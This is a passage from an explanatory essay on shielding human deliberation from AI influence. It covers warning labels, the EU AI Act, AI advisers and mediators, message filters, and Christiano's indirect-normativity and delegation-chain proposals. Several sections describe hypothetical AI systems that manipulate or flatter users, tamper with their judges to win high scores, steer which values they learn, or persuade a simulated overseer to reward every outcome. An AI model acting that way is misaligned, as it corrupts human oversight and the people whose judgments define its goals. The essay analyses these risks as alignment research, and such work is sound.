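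Their participants also rarely noticed the manipulation. Four in five flagged no manipulative messages, and those who resisted best after the dismissible warnings flagged no more of them than the others did. Flattery was especially hard to notice. Participants flagged 4% of the flattering messages and accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with them.

For deliberation, it matters whether a warning makes people more discerning or only harder to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was instructed to use facts and evidence, and it persuaded people who knew its purpose about half as much as people who didn't. None of the three trials of labels and warnings tested whether they reduce an honest adviser's influence less than a manipulative one's. Orchinik and Rand call for research on this. Each trial also lasted one session, and people who see the same warning every day for ten years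 will probably stop reading it.

### Legal bans on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. A company can therefore break the rule without meaning to. The ban applies when a technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate clause bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

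National market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement. They can investigate a system and order it off the market, and people can complain to them directly. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban works better against fraud than against the corruption of someone's values. The authority must work out what a person would have decided without the AI, which is also what makes filtering so difficult. It must also show significant harm, and someone talked into a mistaken view of the good life may have lost no money and feel fine. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it places no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. If Bob writes to Alice as a private citizen, the ban would bind the company that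 sold him the AI but probably not Bob.

Velez and colleagues find it encouraging that their covert chatbot had a weak effect. They conclude that a company that wants to change many minds will have to argue openly, where regulators and customers can see it. But open argument is mostly legal, and it changed people's views the most. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would therefore require campaigns to disclose a chatbot's purpose and instructions, much as the EU's separate rules on political advertisements require them to name their sponsor. They want inspectors to be able to check the disclosures, since a dishonest company would report a harmless purpose.

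### AI advisers

An adviser that works for the user could combine several of these defences. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes a "guardian angel" that monitors a person's mail, chats and documents, and intervenes when she is about to do something she may regret. It might suggest waiting a day before sending an angry email. A related tool for reflection would let the user do most of the talking, ask her questions, and challenge her when something seemed wrong, to help her separate what she wants from what she thinks she ought to want.

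The same research note proposes feeds that recommend what people will still be glad to have read weeks later. Instead of counting clicks, the system would ask people about articles a few days after they read them. This should help filter out junk that people regret reading. It works less well against articles that change people's values, because people whose values have changed will be glad they read the articles that changed them.

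Forethought presents these as rough ideas and reports no trials. It thinks none is clearly out of reach, but that an adviser would have to be very reliable before people tolerated its interruptions. It also notes that the people who most need help with reflection may be the least likely to want it, including important decision-makers in governments and AI companies. It uses the term "fallen angels" for harmful versions of these tools, which manipulate or constrain their users. Who controls a guardian angel matters greatly, because one that reads everything Alice writes would also be extremely effective at manipulating her.

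Even a loyal AI adviser can do harm if people rely on it too much. In a British trial of 6,474 people, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one twenty-minute conversation, and above 60% did so even when the advice was high-stakes. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, warn that citizens who let AI form their opinions may develop less coherent views and become less able to reason alone. They propose making AI help optional, offering several answers instead of one, and deliberately leaving some of the work to the user.

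Users can't easily judge whether an adviser is fair. In experiments that Enríquez and colleagues describe, people thought a chatbot that agreed with them was unbiased and one that disagreed was biased, although the two were equally biased in opposite directions.

### AI mediators

AI can also help groups to deliberate. Enríquez and colleagues report that AI-suggested rewordings have made political arguments between opponents more courteous without changing anyone's position. In a 2025 study by Enríquez, an AI asked people to explain the reasons for their views and added no information. Participants' positions became less extreme, apparently because they considered other people's perspectives. They felt as much in control as people in the comparison groups.

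The best-known mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which researchers described in *Science* in 2024 after experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a political question. The AI drafts many group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and shows the group the draft with the best predicted ranking overall. The members criticize it and the AI revises it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

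This is uncomfortably close to what Bob's AI did with its letters, because the system picks the text it predicts people will approve. The important differences are that everybody knows the purpose, every member's approval counts, and the group can object. But people can approve a statement that is wrong, and a group could agree on one because it avoids the hard part of the question.

Enríquez and colleagues would rather have AI find agreement in what people have already said than write the agreement for them. Finding agreement still requires summarizing, and they cite research showing that AI summaries underrepresent minority views and change with the order in which the AI reads the contributions. Such errors keep the minority's argument from reaching people who might have accepted it, even though no one is manipulating them and no message looks suspicious.

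### Dai's objection to filters

Dai saw a similar danger in filters. Suppose Christiano's filter works by predicting what an uncorrupted Dai would say and flagging anything unusual. Honest people change their minds, so the filter would also have to predict how Dai's views would develop. If Dai reached a conclusion that the filter hadn't predicted and wanted to tell Christiano, Dai's own AI might warn that doing so would make Christiano's AI suspicious and more likely to block Dai from then on. Dai might well keep quiet. Humanity's moral progress would then depend more on what filters predict and let through than on what people actually think.

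Filters could keep unfamiliar ideas from spreading even if they blocked only some of the messages containing them. Suppose filters pass 98% of honest messages with familiar ideas but only half of those with unfamiliar ones. An idea that has to travel through a chain of five people will reach the last of them 90% of the time if it is familiar, and 3% of the time if it isn't. The filters' designers might still report a low overall error rate, because messages with unfamiliar ideas are rare.

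Dai also feared that early errors in the filters would become permanent. People would need to discuss the filters' faults to correct them. But someone who argues that a filter is too strict might be sincere or might be trying to make an attack easier, and people would be relying on the faulty filter to tell the difference.

People could check for errors by reading a random sample of what a filter blocks. With the error rates in the example above, 100 blocked messages would include about 95 honest ones, so the false alarms would be easy to find. The readers would also see about five manipulative messages, and if those were persuasive enough, they would count them as false alarms too and loosen the filter.

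Christiano replied that his AI would judge a message's effects rather than its speaker. This removes the penalty for being unusual, since a surprising message from Dai would pass if Christiano would welcome its effects, while an ordinary one would be blocked if it led him into error. Christiano added that filtering was only a small part of the protection he imagined, alongside deposits, liability and decisions about whom to talk to.

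He conceded, however, that when people are trying to answer a moral question together and some may be sabotaging the discussion, his proposal would look a lot like the one Dai had described. To judge a message's effect, the AI would then need some idea of where honest discussion would have led, which means predicting what honest people would say. A filter good enough to protect such a discussion would therefore already contain a working model of its participants.

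## Deliberation by simulated, idealized humans

An AI that can predict how an undisturbed discussion would go could simply act on the prediction. Simulating the people who deliberate takes this idea furthest. Manipulators can't send messages to a simulation that accepts no outside input, and it might complete ten thousand years of thought in an afternoon. But people have to trust that the simulation will reach the conclusions they would have reached themselves, and no existing system comes close to justifying that trust. Apart from some recent experiments in which language models imitate survey respondents, the arguments for and against the method are about hypothetical systems.

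### Defining a goal by someone's judgment

The EA Forum's entry *Indirect normativity* defines the term as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Similarly, a dying man could write a short will leaving his money to whatever cause his daughter thinks best when she turns forty, without knowing which cause that will be. The approach is attractive because human values are very hard to write down, a difficulty that *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* also describes, and an AI may sacrifice anything its designers leave out.

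The idealized conditions are meant to remove mistakes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives examples in the essay *On the limits of idealized values*. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a mindless robot built by aliens. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity instead if he vividly imagined the lives it could save. An AI that served their considered judgment would stop entertaining the robot and send Denny's money to the charity.

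Paul Christiano turned to simulated deliberation because of a lack of time. He argued that if advanced AI threatens a catastrophe, people should spend their effort on surviving it and leave as much of the philosophy as possible to someone with more time. An early critic compared this to fixing global warming by first building a city on the moon devoted to the problem, and thought living people should work out the answer with the help of computers.

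### Christiano's 2012 design

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) turned the idea into a definition precise enough that a computer could in principle evaluate it. The definition has four parts and is easiest to follow with a particular person in mind, say Alice.

The proposal begins with a mathematical model of one person's brain, say Alice's. Someone puts Alice in a closed room and records what reaches her and how she responds. The model is the simplest program that would have responded in the same way, so nobody has to understand how her brain works. Simplicity is measured by program length. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so if two programs fit the recording equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one counts about a thousand times less. In the forum exchange *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano responds to the worry that minds are too fragile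 to specify this way by arguing that a slightly damaged model makes bad predictions, so the recording quickly rules it out. This only works for damage that affects what Alice does in the room, so a program that perfectly matches a week of her at a desk might still go wrong over centuries of thought.

The second part is a simulated environment, where the modelled Alice is safe and has an extraordinarily powerful computer. She can use it to study, to run copies of herself to argue with, or to design minds better than her own. Christiano thought this part probably mattered more than the recording, which he later called unnecessary. He wanted to define a person's values by what she would do in a favourable environment, rather than by an abstract theory of ideal judgment.

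The simulated person then has a very long time to think, with no rival catching up to her and without the emergency that made people build the AI in a hurry.

The simulation ends by outputting a number, which the real AI aims to maximize. This number can guide the AI only if it depends on what the AI does, so Alice and her helpers would have to write a program that describes the real world, works out how the AI behaves there and scores the result. The AI needs to work out which actions would earn a high score from someone who had thought for that long, but it doesn't need to run the simulation to do so.

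Christiano did not consider this an adequate way to control AI, and said that nobody would want to run an AI with these values. But to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that did not obviously lead to terrible consequences. Because it was precise, critics could raise specific objections. One pointed out that a village fool would presumably make a poor Alice, and asked how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person would be good enough.

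### Reasoning about a number nobody can compute

No physical computer could run Alice's simulation to the end, so the AI would have to reason about its result without seeing it, much as people can tell that 7 multiplied by itself a million times is odd without doing the multiplication. Christiano hoped that an AI could reach similar conclusions about Alice by watching people or asking them. It would probably infer that she would want humanity to survive and keep its options open, which would be enough to guide its behavior for quite a while. He thought an AI as clever as its designers should be able to follow the reasoning that had convinced them.

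This might still be too hard for an AI. It could be very good at making money or designing weapons but bad at drawing conclusions about an enormous abstract program. It would then have great power and only a vague idea of its goal. Christiano later accepted this as a basic concern about the design.

Another objection is that the AI might influence Alice, the person whose judgment defines its goal. The AI would most easily get a high score if she wrote a program that gives every possible world full marks. It can't send her a message, but she wants to know what it will do in the real world, and she has a computer powerful enough to simulate it. If she does, the simulated AI may realize who is watching and try to persuade her to write that program.

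One answer is to keep the AI out of the simulation. The simulation would take no outside input, and Alice would not run the AI, or anything else as dangerous, until she knew how to do it safely. Christiano agreed that she would have to let the AI in eventually, because she could not otherwise score its actions. The protection therefore depends on Alice learning how to run the AI safely before curiosity leads her to run it.

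*An argument against indirect normativity*, a forum post, mentions a further objection that Christiano had agreed was serious. The post withholds the details because the forum banned the topic, but the discussion below it connects the problem with blackmail. An AI that reasons about distant adversaries might give in to their threats, even if they never contact it. One commenter replied that the simulated researchers could notice any problem that people notice today, and could avoid bargaining with anyone until they knew how to do it well. Waiting would help with a danger they can postpone, but not if merely thinking the problem through were enough to cause the harm.

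### The delegation chain

By the time of *Eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021, Christiano had replaced the imaginary Alice in an imaginary room with something closer to the real Alice. In the discussion that followed, he explained that the old design depended on hypothetical people who lived very differently from anyone real and might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. It also depended on the AI answering questions about mathematics far too complex for people to check. Methods for getting honest answers out of an AI seem more likely to work for questions about what will happen to people next week than for questions about such mathematics.

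Christiano and colleagues start with a judgment that Alice can make today. Suppose her AI is deciding whether to lock the door tonight. It predicts two versions of Alice as she would be tomorrow, one for each choice. She asks the AI what happened to each, learns that one missed a meal and the other ate, and says she would rather trust the one who ate. She is only deciding which of the two she would rather have make the next decision, not which choice is better for humanity in the long run.

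The person she picks then does the same for the day after. Since that person doesn't exist yet, the AI predicts what she would say. The result is a delegation chain:

Alice today → H₁ → H₂ → H₃ → … → H_limit

Each H is the previous person's favourite among all the people the AI could help bring about. Because people learn and grow, someone far along the chain should understand questions that Alice can't yet ask, such as whether an alien form of life matters morally. The AI chooses the action that the last person in the chain would like best. In practice, the future is uncertain, so each person chooses between probability distributions over successors. Each would have a say in who comes next and in how the world should go.

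Alice might choose someone other than a later version of herself if she were about to die, or if she thought another person would decide more wisely. Two AI systems could advise her by debating which successor deserves her trust, and could settle factual disputes by questioning the AI that made the predictions.

Christiano and colleagues think the AI needs to know very little about what someone will think in a thousand years. Whatever else H_limit wants, she will not want to be dead or powerless, so the AI should keep people safe, gather influence they can use for many purposes, and wait for instructions. An AI seeking power for itself has a similar planning problem, since it must gather resources for future copies that will gather resources for still later copies. If no AI can plan that far ahead, Alice's AI is at no disadvantage. Unlike the power-seeking AI, it also has to understand what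 Alice means by being safe and how she wants to develop.

The argument assumes that keeping people safe takes a fairly small share of an AI's resources. Suppose it took half of the AI's resources to feed, house and defend Alice. A rival that looked after nobody could invest twice as much, and after a few rounds of growth Alice's share of the world would be tiny. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people are content for AI systems to do little besides the basics while everyone thinks, and that both the people and their AI can follow reasoning about as complex as that in their report.

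A critic also objected that, after each person in the chain picks a favourite successor, the chain may end up in a world that the AI considers very improbable. The AI may predict the people there badly, because it had no other reason to understand such a world. Christiano answered that he would delegate only to people very similar to those who will really exist, ideally so similar that they could not tell that the AI was only considering them. He was scared of relying on very alien humans, who would be hard to predict and might behave strangely. Small errors at each link can still make the chain go wrong.

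### Keeping the judges out of the AI's reach

Making its judges easier to please may take an AI less effort than producing good results. Suppose it is comparing two ten-year plans for Alice. Under plan A, it works hard and leaves her rich enough to pursue whatever she has decided on. Under plan B, it earns little but surrounds her with books and friends that teach her to be happy with a small garden. If the Alice living in each future rates that future, she might give A seven out of ten and B ten, in which case the AI will choose B.

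Christiano and colleagues want an outsider to rate both plans, an Alice from some third possible future who uses the AI's honest answers about what happens in each. She might still give plan A a seven but give plan B a two, because she can see that it leaves that plan's Alice with few resources and a fondness for gardening that seems suspicious. Nothing the AI does to the people inside plan B can change her rating. The idea comes from earlier work on training AI systems with rewards they cannot influence by acting on the source of their feedback.

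Separating the judge from the people whose lives she rates creates its own difficulties. She may have different tastes from theirs, or she may recognize one of the futures as her own and prefer it for that reason. Christiano worried about a related problem. Suppose someone late in the chain realizes that the AI made a serious mistake years ago. If she reports it, the AI will plan a different course from the start and she will never exist, so if she cares about her own life, she has a reason to say that everything went well. If enough people do that, the AI has little reason to avoid the mistake. Christiano had no clear solution, and thought that many other approaches would have a worse version of the same problem.

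Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied a related incentive: an AI system that learns its values as it goes may try to influence which values it learns. For example, suppose the system expects to score 10 if it concludes that Alice wants a quiet life, which is easy to provide, and 4 if it concludes that she wants to reform the world's governments. It gains 6 points by nudging her toward the quiet life. Armstrong describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids this problem. One way to make an agent indifferent is to add 6 points whenever it learns the harder goal, so that it gains nothing by nudging her. But an AI that is indifferent to what Alice comes to want would also be indifferent if Bob manipulated her, so it would need some other reason to protect her.

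### Two related designs

Coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, applies idealization to everyone at once. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that agreed. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes the version for one person as what she would decide with more knowledge, more self-control and time to consider more arguments, so long as the arguments weren't "hacking" her brain. Applying that last condition requires someone who can already tell a good argument from a manipulative one. Yudkowsky also described the result he wanted more fully than the procedure for reaching it, whereas Christiano specified a procedure and left the result open.

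In the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), proposed by the AI safety researcher Tamsin Leake, a real person receives a question, which may be just a block of random data, on a computer and has a fixed time, such as a day, to write an answer. The AI then works out what she would have written if the question had been different. A question can contain an earlier answer, so many such days can add up to a long deliberation, with the person starting each day as she really was on the original morning. *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, by Leake and Persson, sets out the mathematics. Restarting the person each day, rather than simulating her for a thousand years, limits how strange she can become, but a bad idea could still spread through the notes she leaves herself. Commenters also imagined someone in one of the hypothetical days building a hostile AI that takes over the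 answer file. Leake suggested having a thousand copies check one another, but admitted that such an AI might manipulate all of them.

### Attractive worlds that are bad

Even an incorruptible judge can choose badly if the AI shows her too many options. The more futures an AI searches, the more likely it is to find one that appeals to judges far more than it deserves, which researchers sometimes call a "marketing world".

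Suppose Alice rates possible futures out of 100. One in a hundred deserves a score of 80 or more, and none deserves more than 95. One in a million is worthless but looks perfect to her, so she gives it 100. If her AI searches a thousand futures for the one with the highest rating, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a worthless one that looks perfect. If it searches ten million, it will almost certainly find one and choose it.

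A less ambitious AI would stop at the first future that Alice rates at 80 or more. The chance that this is one of the worthless ones is

0.000001 / (0.01 + 0.000001) ≈ 1 in 10,000

By stopping early, Alice gives up the best futures but greatly reduces her risk. However, the calculation assumes that worthless futures are rare among those the AI considers. An AI that builds its proposals around what Alice likes might show her almost nothing but worthless futures, and then stopping early would not help.

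The delegation chain offers a different protection. Alice compares only what might happen to people like her over the next day or so, not whole futures for humanity. She has more experience with such short-term outcomes and can ask detailed questions about them. It is harder to make a missed dinner look attractive than to hide what is wrong with a distant civilization. She could still miss a subtle change to her values. To catch such changes, Christiano and colleagues rely on the averaging test, which compares many versions of her who looked equally good in advance.

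### Different idealizations, different answers

Carlsmith doubts the assumption, shared by all of these proposals, that there is something definite for Alice to conclude. He imagines a version of himself with complete information, which would need a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that compute something no present human can understand, which he describes as a little like happiness but not conscious. The ordinary Joe would rather have a world of puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a ridiculously serious mistake. Joe has no way to tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has just come to have alien values.

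In a smaller case of the same difficulty, Joe, who thinks of himself as an altruist, learns that a novel would turn him into an egoist, as it does most of its readers. The novel contains no false statements or errors of logic. Joe's idealized self will end up thinking that altruism was a mistake if he reads it, and that the book is brainwashing if he avoids it. Someone has to decide whether to include the book in the simulation, and that decision may determine the result.

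Carlsmith considers several ways to choose the right idealization. Giving people all the facts, though seemingly neutral, doesn't settle how they should weigh conflicting values, and the order in which they learn the facts may change their conclusions. Using the procedure that a person favours now would make their present opinion about procedures impossible to correct, and they may not have a consistent one. Using the procedure that their idealized self would favour is circular, since even a brainwashed person would probably approve of the brainwashing.

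Adding more checks doesn't obviously help either. If ten copies of Joe thought for a thousand years while another ten checked each step, Joe could still ask for a hundred copies, a billion years, or someone to check the checkers.

The usual reply is that most reasonable procedures might reach roughly the same conclusions. A simulation has an advantage over a sanctuary here because researchers could run it many times. They could give a hundred copies of Alice the same library in a hundred different orders and count how many reached each conclusion. If ninety-five agreed, the reading order would seem not to matter much. If they reached six different conclusions, nobody should treat any one of those as her true opinion. Agreement would be weaker evidence of a correct conclusion than it might seem, though, because all hundred copies would share Alice's blind spots. Carlsmith also raises the possibility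 that a wrong idea could be so infectious that every version of a person would adopt it on the way to full information.

Imperfect agreement might be good enough for some purposes. Few of Joe's idealized selves would want to fill the universe with helium, and he might reasonably prefer the world that any of them would create to the one he would create today without further thought. Carlsmith thinks that people can choose to give their hypothetical selves this kind of authority, but he rejects the idea that a hypothetical self can make that choice for them.

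This somewhat weakens the case for simulation. If the answer were already fixed and Alice just hadn't worked it out, a computer could work it out for her, as it could do her sums. But if she partly creates her values by making choices, a simulation that makes those choices for her has not discovered what she wanted.

### Whether the simulated people matter

A detailed enough model of Alice might be conscious. If so, ten copies thinking for a thousand years would live ten thousand years in total, possibly in loneliness or despair, and ending the simulation might amount to killing them. The modelled Alice could make this much worse by using her powerful computer to simulate whole societies. Critics of the 2012 design imagined an AI using up a large part of the universe to calculate the answer, with a great many people suffering as it did so.

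Defenders reply that the AI only has to reason about what the simulation would output. Historians reason about what Napoleon might have done after winning at Waterloo, and nobody thinks this creates a suffering Napoleon. The 2021 design relies more openly on such reasoning. Christiano expects the AI to reason about future people very abstractly, without predicting anything they actually say.

This may force a choice between accuracy and safety. An AI can predict in the abstract that Alice will want to stay alive, but it probably can't predict in the same way whether she would accept a subtle argument about population ethics after fifty years of thought. That might require working through her thoughts in so much detail that the prediction would itself be a mind, and nobody knows how much detail that takes. For QACI, Leake agreed that the AI could save the simulated people and let them live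 in the good world they helped create. That might compensate them for their work, but none of them would have agreed to do the work beforehand.

### How well models imitate individuals today

All of this assumes that an AI can predict a particular person, and language models now allow a crude test of that. In 2024, the computer scientist Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which predicted how that person would answer questions. On a large social survey, the model matched people's answers 69% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the model was about 85% as good at reproducing their answers as they were. It did less well on games in which players divide money, where its choices had a correlation of 0.66 with theirs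 after a similar adjustment for people's own consistency.

A larger set of tests the following year was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's response and the twin's was about 0.2, which means the twins captured about 4% of the variation between people (0.2 squared). The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model given no information about the individual.

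The two results can be reconciled, because a model can achieve high accuracy just by predicting what people in general tend to say. Suppose 80 people out of 100 think that courts are too lenient. A model that gives this answer for everyone will be right 80% of the time, but it can't identify the 20 people who disagree. This is a serious defect for deliberation, because the people with unusual views are often the ones the others need to hear. A thousand twins that all lean towards the typical answer would also agree with one another too easily, and their agreement might be mistaken for the convergence that defenders of idealization hope for.

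Peng and colleagues found that the twins relied on stereotypes and tended to be more rational than the people they imitated. The extra rationality came from the language model, whose patterns of reasoning replaced the person's, so it was not a step toward idealized deliberation.

Newer models may well do better. But even a perfect score would only show that a model can predict what people say now, while simulating their deliberation requires predicting what they would say after years of thought. Researchers could test a small part of this by having a model predict how each member of a discussion group will change her mind over a month, sealing the predictions, and comparing them with what happens. No such test could check the conclusions that people would take decades to reach, which are the ones for which a simulation would be most useful.

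Christiano later held that people should move their deliberation into simulation only when they are ready, which may be long after it becomes possible. The delegation chain allows for this, since anyone in it can hand the next judgment to a machine or to a computed model of herself. Christiano and colleagues thought it more important to ensure that people who prefer to grow slowly, in ordinary human ways, do not become irrelevant while they wait. As long as Alice's AI can protect her share of the future, she loses little by thinking for another ten years before deciding whether to trust a simulation with the rest of her deliberation.

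## Who may authorize the protection and accept its results

Alice can decide for herself whether to trust a simulation with her share of the future, but a decision about settling other stars would also bind billions of people who never entered a sanctuary, adjusted a filter or wrote a simulation. Telling them the decision is correct won't settle the matter, because people who disagree about what is right will also disagree about whether the decision is correct. Philosophers call a decision legitimate if even those who dislike it have good reason to go along with it. Nobody has run a protected process on this scale, so the evidence comes from constitutional conventions, citizens' assemblies and referendums.

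### Three grounds for accepting a decision

John Locke thought a government may bind people because they have consented to it. Few people consent explicitly, so Locke argued that they consent tacitly by living in a country and using its roads. David Hume replied that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep doesn't accept the captain's authority just by not jumping into the sea. People who dislike a plan for all of humanity would have even less chance to leave.

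A prediction that people would have consented after enough thought is not consent, though defenders of simulation might appeal to one. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to similar arguments on the ground that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. For example, even if a model reliably predicts that a woman would sell her house, the buyer may not move in until she has sold it.

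A fair procedure can bind people who never agreed to the result. In May 1949, Bavaria's parliament voted against West Germany's new constitution but resolved to accept it if two-thirds of the states approved. A sanctuary that draws its members by lot can also appeal to the fairness of its procedure, since everyone had the same chance of being chosen, but a filter designed by one company can't.

The third ground is public justification, which requires people who hold power to give reasons that others could accept. Pettit (2024), in *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy*, imagines people on a beach forming a human chain to rescue a swimmer. They may disagree about whether the tallest person should go first and still agree that height is relevant. By arguing, a group learns which kinds of reasons its members will listen to, even if it never reaches agreement. After ten years together,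 members of a sanctuary might treat as obvious a kind of reason that nobody outside recognizes, and after a thousand simulated years they could drift much further from what outsiders accept.

Human authorship may also contribute something that accuracy can't replace. *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) separates the "easy" problems of AI-made law, such as accuracy and accountability, from the "hard" problem of whether such law can be as legitimate as law made by people. If it can't, the results of even a perfect simulation could only be advisory.

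### Choosing the members and writing the rules

The political theorist Jon Elster compared assemblies that wrote constitutions in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995). An authority usually convenes such an assembly and a mechanism selects its members, but neither has much control over what the assembly does. The Continental Congress told the Philadelphia convention of 1787 to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution, sent it to special state conventions rather than the legislatures, and declared that approval by nine states would be enough, although their instructions required approval by every state. The French assembly of 1789 also ignored its instructions.

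People in a sanctuary who are asked whether to settle other stars might propose a plan for governing Earth. The organizers can write a narrow mandate, but it is binding only if people outside can refuse any proposal that exceeds it.

Whoever chooses the selection rule can also bias the result. After the fall of communism in Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel's movement wrote the law for electing the constituent assembly. The movement would probably have swept the election under a majority system, but it chose proportional representation so that all sides, including the Communists, would have seats. Rivals are more likely to trust a rule when they can see that it disadvantages the people who wrote it.

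Members may also design institutions that benefit themselves. Elster describes how the drafters of the Czech constitution gave deputies such broad immunity that they escaped traffic penalties. He therefore recommends special assemblies over ordinary legislatures, which tend to give themselves a large role. *The Citizen as Founder*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Blount, reports preliminary evidence that doesn't support this suspicion. A sanctuary could address the risk simply by barring its members from any office their proposals create, much as the French assembly barred its own members from the first ordinary legislature.

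Setting a filter or defining an idealization gives more power than picking members, because a small technical choice can affect every later conclusion. The work also takes expertise, so it can't be left entirely to people drawn by lot. Experts could prepare several versions for a randomly drawn panel to choose from, but the panel would depend on the experts' account of how the versions differ. Weinberg argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026) that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

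People who write constitutions can get past a disagreement by choosing vague words, and Elster wanted to limit the role of lawyers partly because they resist such wording. Programmers who design a filter cannot leave disputes open in this way, because the filter must either block a given message or let it through. Letting people choose their own filters would avoid a collective decision and rest on actual consent, but it may leave groups with too little in common to deliberate together.

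### Who loses from each method

Christiano expected decoupling to be politically contentious because any version would help some people at others' expense. Nearly every way of protecting deliberation takes an advantage away from people who can afford a lot of advertising and people whose positions sound best in a shouting match. They have good reason to use these advantages against the plan while they still have them. People who simply want something from Earth to spread through the universe would also lose, since unrestrained competition favors that outcome.

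A pause in competition hurts different parties than decoupling does, because it makes advanced AI and military strength less valuable. A state that leads in either might therefore support decoupling while a weaker rival holds out for a pause. Both could sincerely say they want to protect deliberation.

A sanctuary takes influence away from lobbyists, celebrities, journalists and preachers, who depend on access to decision-makers. It also excludes many people who can't go away for ten years, such as parents of small children. A filter favors people the recipient already knows, and a deposit system favors the rich. Simulation disadvantages people who have few records or whom models predict badly, and it may offend people whose faith forbids handing moral decisions to a machine.

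These losses don't all count equally against a method. An advertiser who can no longer buy votes has lost an advantage that a fair procedure need not preserve. A mother passed over in the draw because she can't leave her children has lost her equal chance of being heard, and the organizers owe her a remedy, perhaps family housing or a seat in a shorter session.

### Secrecy and publicity

Organizers must also decide how much outsiders may see. The Philadelphia delegates met in secret to guard against their own vanity. James Madison later explained that members who had taken a position in public would have felt obliged to defend it, whereas in private they could yield to a better argument. In Paris in 1789, the assembly debated before spectators. Radical delegates insisted on roll-call votes so they could circulate their opponents' names around the city, and many members spoke and voted against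 their convictions out of fear. Elster thinks this fear contributed a good deal to the defeat of proposals for a second chamber and an absolute veto for the king.

Secrecy also has a drawback, because members no longer need to present their proposals as good for everyone. Madison's notes from Philadelphia record hard bargaining as well as fine reasoning. When the small states hinted that they might find a foreign ally, Gouverneur Morris answered that the country must be united, and added, "If persuasion does not unite it, the sword will." This is like the tallest man in Pettit's beach example refusing to join the chain unless he can stand at the front. The others may give in, but he has given them no reason to think that putting him there is the best way to save the swimmer.

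Elster recommends secret committees followed by public debate in the full assembly, and thinks Spain came close to the right balance in 1978. Its committee met in secret, and parties could submit drafts of individual provisions but not whole constitutions. His evidence is a handful of historical cases that differ in many ways besides secrecy, so it can't show how much secrecy affected the outcomes.

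A sanctuary can't hold live public debates without opening a channel to the outside. It could instead record its discussions and publish them, without the speakers' names, before any vote on the result. Members could then change their minds without embarrassment, and voters could check whether the conclusion rested on argument or on a deal. An AI that can recognize people by their style could still identify the speakers, so members would still have some reason to be careful.

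A simulation's designers should publish its full definition before running it, commit to a number of runs and release every result. Otherwise they could run ten versions and release only the one they like, which would put the public in the same position as someone reading a letter that an AI picked from many drafts. A filter is harder to make public because attackers could use a published copy to test their messages. Its operators could instead publish their aims and error rates and let inspectors from rival groups examine the rest.

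### Shapiro's case against deliberative bodies

In *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, the political scientist Ian Shapiro (2017) argues that better rules won't solve the problem of bargaining, because deliberation depends on good faith, which no institution can guarantee. Requiring a jury to be unanimous is supposed to make its members talk through the evidence, but it also gives power to a stubborn juror with time to spare, because everyone else wants to go home. Small parties in coalitions and senators who use the filibuster can exploit similar rules. People with intense preferences and plenty of money gain most from such rules.

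Shapiro thinks that taking power away from a deliberative body doesn't help much. Citizens' juries that only advise can deliberate honestly, but nobody has to listen to them. Britain's House of Lords deliberated best after 1911, when it had lost most of its power, and became more partisan after the 1999 reforms gave it more legitimacy.

A sanctuary avoids part of this problem. Shapiro mentions centrist Republican senators who dropped their interest in a climate bill in 2009 after activists threatened to run challengers against them. Nobody can threaten a sanctuary's members this way, because they are drawn by lot and can't receive messages. The stubborn juror is still a danger, because a unanimity rule would let one such member hold up the rest. Majority voting would remove that power, and publishing the minority's reasons would preserve its arguments.

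Shapiro's remedy is more competition between two strong parties. They should argue over what they would do in government, and voters should throw out the one that fails. This works best when voters can see the results and reverse them at the next election. They couldn't do that with a decision to settle other stars, because its effects might take centuries to appear. *AI and Democratic Publics*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, also criticizes the emphasis on deliberation and random selection, and favors studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together.

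Still, competition disciplines people who reason badly. Christiano worried that a community with terrible standards of reasoning could keep its share of the world's resources indefinitely if nobody could outcompete it. He hoped societies might keep some safe rivalry, such as states competing to be the best place to live, while protecting deliberation from wars and propaganda.

### AI agents as partners in deliberation

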